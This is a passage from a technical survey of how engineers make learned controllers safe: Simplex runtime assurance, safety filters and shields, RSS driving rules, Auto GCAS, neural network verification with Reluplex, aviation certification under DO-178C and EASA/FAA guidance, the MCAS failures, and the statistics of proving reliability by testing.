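The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that she has proved correct. She lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. She also sets a time limit and checks that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

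A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The Simplex monitor checks something easier, namely whether the fallback could still recover after the command. Each control cycle goes like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback could recover from that state, the command goes through, whether or not it is a good one.
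4. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and keeps control until the machine is well inside the envelope again.

Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes this as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback. According to Sha, they must prove that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed.

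Unlike N-version programming, Simplex doesn't depend on programs failing independently. The complex controller doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the fallback is. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 paper, Foo says the paper's main lesson is that a simple, reliable core is more valuable than diversity for its own sake.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes runtime assurance for aircraft more generally.

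### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

Suppose a learned controller drives a car, and the fallback can only brake. (A real one might steer for the hard shoulder to reach a mitigated risk condition.) The car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The brakes start to act after a reaction time τ and then slow the car at a rate b. The fallback can prevent a collision only if

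d ≥ vτ + v²/2b

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop.

If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car hits it at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h), even though the fallback works perfectly. The monitor therefore has to step in while the car still looks safe.

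The monitor also has to allow for what the learned controller could do before the next check. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car could travel another 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s. It would then need 27.2 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch at 28.7 metres instead of 26.25.

Most machines have no such simple formula. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies Simplex to a pendulum balanced upright by a motor-driven arm, which a neural network normally controls. The pendulum's state is described by two angles and how fast each is changing. The researchers estimated the region of states from which a simple conventional controller, the fallback, could recover. They then combined the angles and speeds into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and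 1 at the region's edge. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control to the network at 0.1, because without a gap between the thresholds the two controllers might swap back and forth many times a second. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network's commands drove it towards a fall, and the fallback recovered it.

They left out the prediction step because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. The omission never caused a problem in their experiments, but they warn other designers to account for it.

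The same team had a neural network drive a small rover in a corridor, with safety software that cut the rover's speed near obstacles. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the software triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The network and the safety software shared one computer, so the team had to partition its processors, memory and ports to stop faults from spreading. They found that this added considerable complexity, which is a problem because the method's safety depends on keeping the trusted part simple.

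### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch can be abrupt, because the car goes from the learned controller's command straight to full braking. A safety filter instead changes each command by as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For the car, ignoring reaction time, it can be

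h = d − v²/2b

This is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The gap may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may do so, and it never falls below zero.

To apply this rule, the filter has to turn it into a limit on the car's acceleration, a. The distance d shrinks at a rate v, and v changes at a rate a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives

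a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α at 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s would have these limits:

| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41.25 | 2.25 |
| 48.75 | 30 | 0 |
| 33.75 | 15 | −3 |
| 18.75 | 0 | −6 |

At 60 metres the car may still speed up a little. At 48.75 metres it may only hold its speed, and at the edge of the envelope it must brake fully. (A car under this filter would have slowed down well before then.)

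The car has to stop accelerating at a distance of v/α + v²/2b. This is the Simplex formula with 1/α in place of the reaction time, so an α of 2 gives 26.25 metres again. A higher α lets the learned controller drive freely for longer, but the car then has to brake harder.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the drawbacks of filters. For complicated machines, the filter has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every control cycle. It may not finish in time, or there may be no solution if the limits conflict. Near the edge of the envelope, small fluctuations can turn the limit on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Finding a valid h for a machine with complicated dynamics and limited motors is also an open problem.

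Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This is smoother than switching but hard to prove safe, because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left round a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the machine straight into it.

### Shields and rules of the road

Shielding applies runtime assurance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers build a simplified model of the world with a finite number of states and mark every state in which harm occurs. They then mark every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until no more states qualify. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the machine in unmarked states. The shield either offers the learner only such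 actions or replaces any other action the learner chooses with one of them.

For example, the shield keeps a warehouse robot out of a dead-end aisle if a forklift could follow it in. Entering the aisle wouldn't itself cause a collision, but every action after that might. A shield can also work during training, so the robot doesn't have to crash to learn. The main difficulty is the number of states. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states, and a street has far more than ten variables.

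Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of rules for cars. It starts from the fact that no car can be safe whatever other drivers do, so it specifies what a car may assume about them. The rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its reaction time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The car in front has speed u and maximum braking B. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 6 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², the gap is 15 metres. For a stationary obstacle it would be 29 metres. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way, places with a restricted view, and the duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another.

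A shield's envelope is computed, whereas people wrote the RSS rules as formulas that a regulator can read and dispute. This seems an advantage, because values such as B depend partly on how much risk society will accept. For example, 15 metres is not enough if the car in front hits a lorry and stops dead, but a rule that allowed for this would need gaps so long that other drivers would keep pulling into them.

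### Overruling a fighter pilot

The untrusted controller can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more painkiller. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often he presses it.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots from their own mistakes in a similar way. Pilots who black out in a hard turn or lose their sense of direction can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

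Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft is clear.

As a rough calculation, suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 200 m/s and takes one second to roll upright. It loses 100 metres of height during the roll and about 135 metres during the pull-up, so the recovery has to start at least 235 metres above the ground. As with the car, the distance includes both reaction and recovery.

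To avoid nuisance activations, the collision avoidance system is designed to wait until the last instant before pulling up. Fighter pilots dive and fly low as part of their job, and a system that pulled up whenever they came near the ground would get in the way. They can override it, and if it interrupted them they might well do so habitually, just as factory workers bypass interlocks. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* reports that fighter pilots were among those who opposed the system at first.

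In development tests, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014. On its web page *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, including a student who lost consciousness during a training flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

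For comparison, *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 crashes of this kind and 24 deaths among Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of the deaths. A count of saves can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of surviving without the system, so the saves are good evidence that it works. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

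### Sensors and the cost of caution

All of these methods depend on knowing where the machine is and what is around it. Wetsig writes in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database, so it presumably can't avoid a new radio mast missing from the database.

A car can't rely on a map to avoid a parked van, so it has to detect the van itself. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer in a simulator that finds obstacles from lidar measurements using geometry, with no learned component. Engineers can prove that it detects an object of a given height within a certain distance, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. If detection is certain only within 20 metres, the braking formula above allows at most 12.8 m/s (46 km/h).

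The researchers made a learned driving system fail to detect an obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped every time with it.

They then moved the obstacle into the next lane, close to the car's path but not in it. The learned system drove past safely in all ten runs. With the safety layer, the car finished only one run in ten, because the layer had no information about lanes and braked for the obstacle. When the researchers gave the layer the learned system's estimate of where the lanes were, the car finished seven runs, taking about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone.

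Using the lane estimate makes the safety layer depend on the software it is meant to guard against. If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the layer may dismiss an obstacle directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues answer that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that the two functions are independent because neither uses the other's output. The first point is fair. The second is less convincing because both outputs came from one network with the same camera and lidar data, so a common cause could make both wrong.

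The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move. It still holds for a vehicle moving away, which makes it useful on motorways, but it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

### The model and the fallback

An envelope is reliable only if the model used to calculate it is accurate. If rain cuts the car's braking from 6 m/s² to 3, a monitor that switches at 26.25 metres will let the car hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s. The designer could always assume wet roads, but then the monitor would have to switch at 45 metres even on dry days.

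Jäger and colleagues faced this problem with a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They calculated the envelope in advance, then made the main controller steer the wrong way. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, the monitor kept the robot within 0.98 metres of its path by checking only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead.

With the same setting, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When it looked half a second ahead, the robot stayed within the limit with either of two fallback controllers alone, but slightly exceeded it in some tests when it could switch between them. When it looked 0.75 seconds ahead, it stayed within 0.68 metres in every test.

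The team then let a neural network drive, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallback took over about once per run. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 0.6 seconds by experiment. The proof applies to the equations, so confidence in the real robot rests partly on a few tests.

Damage can also make an accurate model wrong. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex may stop working correctly after a physical failure, because the machine no longer behaves as its designers assumed. For example, an aircraft with a damaged wing might not be able to complete a recovery that was safe when the wing was intact. The paper's alternative design aims to handle software and physical failures together.

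Runtime assurance needs a fallback simple enough to verify. A car can brake and a fighter jet can pull up, but if a walking robot needs a learned controller even to crouch, engineers have no verified fallback to switch to.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The design still includes a verified safe controller. Where nobody can build one, engineers need evidence about the learned component itself, such as a mathematical proof about the network.

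## Can learned software meet the rules for aircraft?

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for showing that ordinary software is safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have spent several years working out how to apply those rules to neural networks.

### From the severity of a failure to a line of code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. US and European authorities both accept it as a way to show compliance, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers first assess how a function's failure would affect the aircraft. The worst credible effect sets a design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

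| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
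| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

The size of the aircraft matters too. A catastrophic failure on a large airliner leads to level A, but on many light aircraft the same failure may require only level C, as EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains. (EUROCAE is the European body that writes aviation equipment standards.)

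At levels A to C, every line of source code must trace to a requirement, which must trace to a broader requirement for the system. Checking these links in both directions reveals requirements that have not been implemented and code that may do something nobody asked for.

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run, which they call structural coverage. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. A single test, low with the gear up, runs the warning statement and is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A needs three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Together they show that the height and the gear each change the outcome. If no test runs a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing,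 or the code shouldn't be there.

### Full coverage from a single test

The code of a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds numbers. Every unit takes part in the calculation for every input, so one test case can achieve 100% code coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. In conventional software, different behaviours mostly sit in different branches of the code, and coverage shows which branches the tests missed. A network's behaviour depends instead on its learned numbers, so a test with one photograph of a runway can run all the code without showing whether the network will misread the next photograph.

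Tracing fails for a similar reason. An auditor could trace the loop to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the weights", but any network would meet that requirement, whatever it was trained to do. She needs to know why one of the weights is 0.37, and no requirement explains that.

The National Academies suggest a different kind of specification, in which engineers would divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as landing in fog or at dusk, and set an accuracy target and a data requirement for each. A separate team would collect its own data to verify the result. With a target for each scenario, a network's good performance in common conditions could not hide poor performance in rare ones, as it can in an average error rate.

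But the approach assumes that the data vary in all the ways that matter, and nobody can check that before the system is in use. If no runway in either team's data had fresh snow along one edge, the tests wouldn't show how the network handles such a runway. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they can't guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

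### What Reluplex proved

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody thought to test. The best-known attempt to prove something useful about an aircraft's neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for much aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

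Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from no turn to a weak or strong turn to either side. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are at the same height (nine values). The networks were experimental, and no authority had certified them.

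Each unit is of a type called ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. If we knew which units were at zero, the rest of the network would reduce to linear formulas, which are easy to check. But 300 units can be zero or positive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many for any computer to check one by one.

A network with two units shows how a proof can avoid most of that work. Suppose its output is

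y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. A quick method looks at each unit separately. The first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. We can then split the problem at x = 1. Below that, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. Above it, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the property for every value of x in the range, of which there are infinitely many.

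Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program called Reluplex that works on this principle. It extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints, and splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. They used it to check ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, though they checked some properties on only one network. For example, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed.

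Reluplex also found an input for which the network gave the wrong advice. The two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice had been a weak left turn, so the network should have either continued that advice or stopped advising a turn, but it did neither. Reluplex ran out of time before it could determine whether a network ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height.

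### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where the leading tools solve nearly all the ACAS Xu problems, each within a few minutes. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025. In the competition, the best tools have also proved some properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

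This seems to contradict the National Academies, who write that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The difference lies mostly in what the proofs cover. An ACAS Xu proof can cover a whole class of encounters, because five inputs describe each one. VGG-16 takes 150,528 inputs, one for each colour of each pixel, and a typical proof shows that tiny changes to one photograph can't change the network's answer, but doesn't cover a second photograph of the same object from a different angle.

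Proofs about images also lack a good specification, because nobody can define a runway or a person in terms of pixels. And a verifier can't prove a property the network doesn't have. According to the National Academies, the best networks have not scored much above 70 percent accuracy on a well-established test of resistance to deliberately altered images.

Proof is currently most useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, particularly those that imitate a table or algorithm engineers already have, which then serves as a specification. Engineers have no such table or algorithm for a network that recognises runways.

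### From the network to the aircraft

An ACAS Xu network gives advice repeatedly as the aircraft move, and each turn they make changes its next inputs. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence, so even a complete proof about the network would not show that they miss each other.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the loop formed by the networks' advice and the aircraft's response. Even under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately and an intruder that flies straight, they found cases in which the aircraft collided. The networks could therefore satisfy sensible properties individually and still fail to prevent collisions. This is the strongest reason not to treat verification of a network as verification of the aircraft, but it also shows that formal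 analysis of the whole loop can find faults that checks on the network miss.

The aircraft's computer can introduce further differences, because developers train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on more limited hardware, where rounding may differ. Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can make a network misclassify an input that a verifier had declared safe. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to check that the installed network matches the trained one after integration, because checking software and hardware items separately can't confirm it.

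A proof about the aircraft would also have to cover the sensors, the delay before it turns and the other pilot's behaviour. Engineers can prove some of this and must assume the rest, so an assessor needs to see the assumptions as well as the proof. Runtime assurance can reduce how much depends on the network, but only if the fallback can handle the same situation.

### The rules as of late 2026

EASA began with general rules, publishing its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to them, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules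 to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI may act under their oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the severity of a failure. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, and EASA calls it the last such paper planned under its current roadmap.

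The technical detail is supposed to come from a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. It adds a development process for the learned component between the existing processes for systems and for software. Developers define what the component must do, manage the data, train the model and verify it, then show that it still performs as well after installation. Existing standards such as DO-178C still apply to the code that runs the model.

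The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE then moved the date to the third quarter in its annual report, and its working group's page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on how the standard might apply to reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. These limits exclude learned components from the most critical functions on airliners. They might not do so on light aircraft, where a function whose failure would be catastrophic can still be assigned level C, although an authority could impose extra conditions.

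The FAA started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap calls for using existing certification methods where they work, beginning with low-risk uses and learning from each one. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. The FAA will address learned AI first.

One of its first cases was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and it is at level D because the pilot can ignore its recommendation. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including the conditions of use, the training data and the test results, but that agreement doesn't itself approve a product. Level D made this an easier case to start with, because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing to source code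 at that level.

The FAA and EASA disagree about what evidence matters most. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises how developers build a network over how well the finished network performs. It wants requirements for measurable characteristics of each network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The concern is reasonable, since a careful team can follow every step and still train a poor network. But measurements depend on test data that resemble real flights, and developers get such data by following a disciplined process. EASA's guidance also asks for some measurement, including a quantified limit on how much worse a network might do on new data.

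Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want the authorities to accept each other's findings so that companies don't have to certify everything twice. Their employers would benefit, but requiring two incompatible sets of evidence wouldn't clearly make anyone safer.

Research on the higher levels continues. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues try out a method called Overarching Properties on a system that uses AI to line an aircraft up with a runway. The method replaces a fixed list of objectives with an argument that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system achieves it, and that nothing else the system does causes unacceptable harm. This avoids meaningless coverage figures, but someone still has to supply convincing evidence for each claim. Another FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine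 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems confidently.

### An automatic landing without learned software

Aircraft can already do a lot on their own without neural networks. Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first certified on a light aircraft in 2020, can land a plane whose pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. Autoland then chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, flies there, lands and stops the plane.

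Garmin could do this with conventional software because engineers can write down most of the task. The system gets its position from satellite navigation and the runway's position from a database, so it doesn't need to recognise a runway in an image. It also announces by radio what it is going to do, so controllers can clear other aircraft out of the way, which makes its surroundings more predictable.

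In December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. It was the system's first complete landing in a real emergency. Autoland had activated automatically. The two pilots on board were wearing oxygen masks, and according to the operator they chose to leave the system in control while they monitored it. One landing is little evidence of how often the system would fail, and these pilots could have intervened. Still, the landing shows that software that fits the existing rules can handle a complicated emergency.

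### MCAS and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX also used conventional software, and its certification went badly wrong. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically in those conditions. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

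On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, so MCAS pushed it down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS activated again. Both aircraft eventually crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The software did what its specification required. The serious mistake came earlier, when Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it would set off. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the one-sensor design would have broken the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Stricter software objectives alone would not have saved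 the aircraft, because perfectly coded software would still have acted on the faulty sensor's readings.

Boeing's own employees carried out much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. US law allows this, partly because manufacturers have engineers and knowledge that the FAA lacks. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but information about the changes was scattered across documents and did not reach everyone who needed it.

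In its 2020 report, the US House transport committee blamed faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. It described conflicts of interest in the delegation system and cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS.

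A committee that advised the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should continue to use delegation. Airliners became very safe under that system, so the crashes don't show that manufacturers' engineers should never make findings. But the FAA should have understood MCAS well enough to notice that its classification was wrong.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, in part by requiring the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating approval of certain new safety-critical features. When the FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026).

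That kind of review will be harder for a learned component, because reading its code reveals little about how it will behave. EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise and test evidence they need, and which parts they can review directly. An authority that can't examine the data or run its own tests would depend on the applicant's account of a neural network, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's account of MCAS.

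## How much testing would show that a machine is safe enough?

If reading a neural network's code reveals little about how a machine will behave, an authority can ask for a long test run and count the failures. This works well when people can accept a fairly high failure rate. But the worst failures have to be very rare, and showing that they are takes a very long time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n failure-free trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that

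p ≤ 3/n

For example, if the wheeled robot stops for 300 people in a row, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most one person in 100. This means that a robot with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this robot is 95% likely to meet the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

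For airliners, a common requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a system with that failure rate were installed on 1,000 aircraft, there would still be about a 10% chance of one such failure in the fleet over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 340 years.

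Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

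Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fairer test would allow some deaths and compare the car's death rate with the human rate, but it would take even longer. Kalra and Paddock found that a car with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

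### Two warnings from 1993

Engineers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix bugs, but reaching very high reliability this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the reliability needed for flight control after 23 fixes, but the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

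Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli estimate that testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, so its tests would take over a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a failure-free record should raise an observer's confidence in a program. If she starts with no view about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, again starting with no view, she must first see it run for a billion. If she tests it for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million, she must already expect close to a million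 before the test starts.

A developer's good record can't justify such a strong belief. After n successful projects and no failures, the formula gives the next project a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would still leave a one in twelve chance that the next project fails.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some complex systems turn out to be extremely reliable, but argued that nobody could know this until the systems had been in use for a very long time. They suggested designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. About 30,000 failure-free tests could support that figure, if the tests resembled real demands.

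At such modest levels, measurement is often practical. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who can quantify software reliability but merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Getting more from each test

Most driving is uneventful, so testers can skip it and stage the dangerous moments. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. If the car handles 3,000 staged encounters without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in at most one in 1,000 of them, or once per 100 million miles. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 300 million miles.

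This reduction in testing depends on knowing how often pedestrians step out, and on staging encounters that vary as much as real ones do. Staged tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Testers could have exposed the fault in Cruise's robotaxi only with a scenario in which another car throws a pedestrian into its path. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer statistical rules on when to stop such testing and how much risk remains afterwards.

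Simulators make these tests easier to run. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. That is 36 times the 275 million miles needed to settle the question of deaths, but simulated miles don't count the same as real ones, because a simulator may leave out whatever causes the real failure, as the delivery robot's simulation left out wheel slip.

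Engineers can test a simulator's credibility by running the same manoeuvre in simulation and on a track, then comparing the results. This is hardest for violent, rare events because there is little real data to compare against. Yet engineers also need simulation to interpret real driving. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the model.

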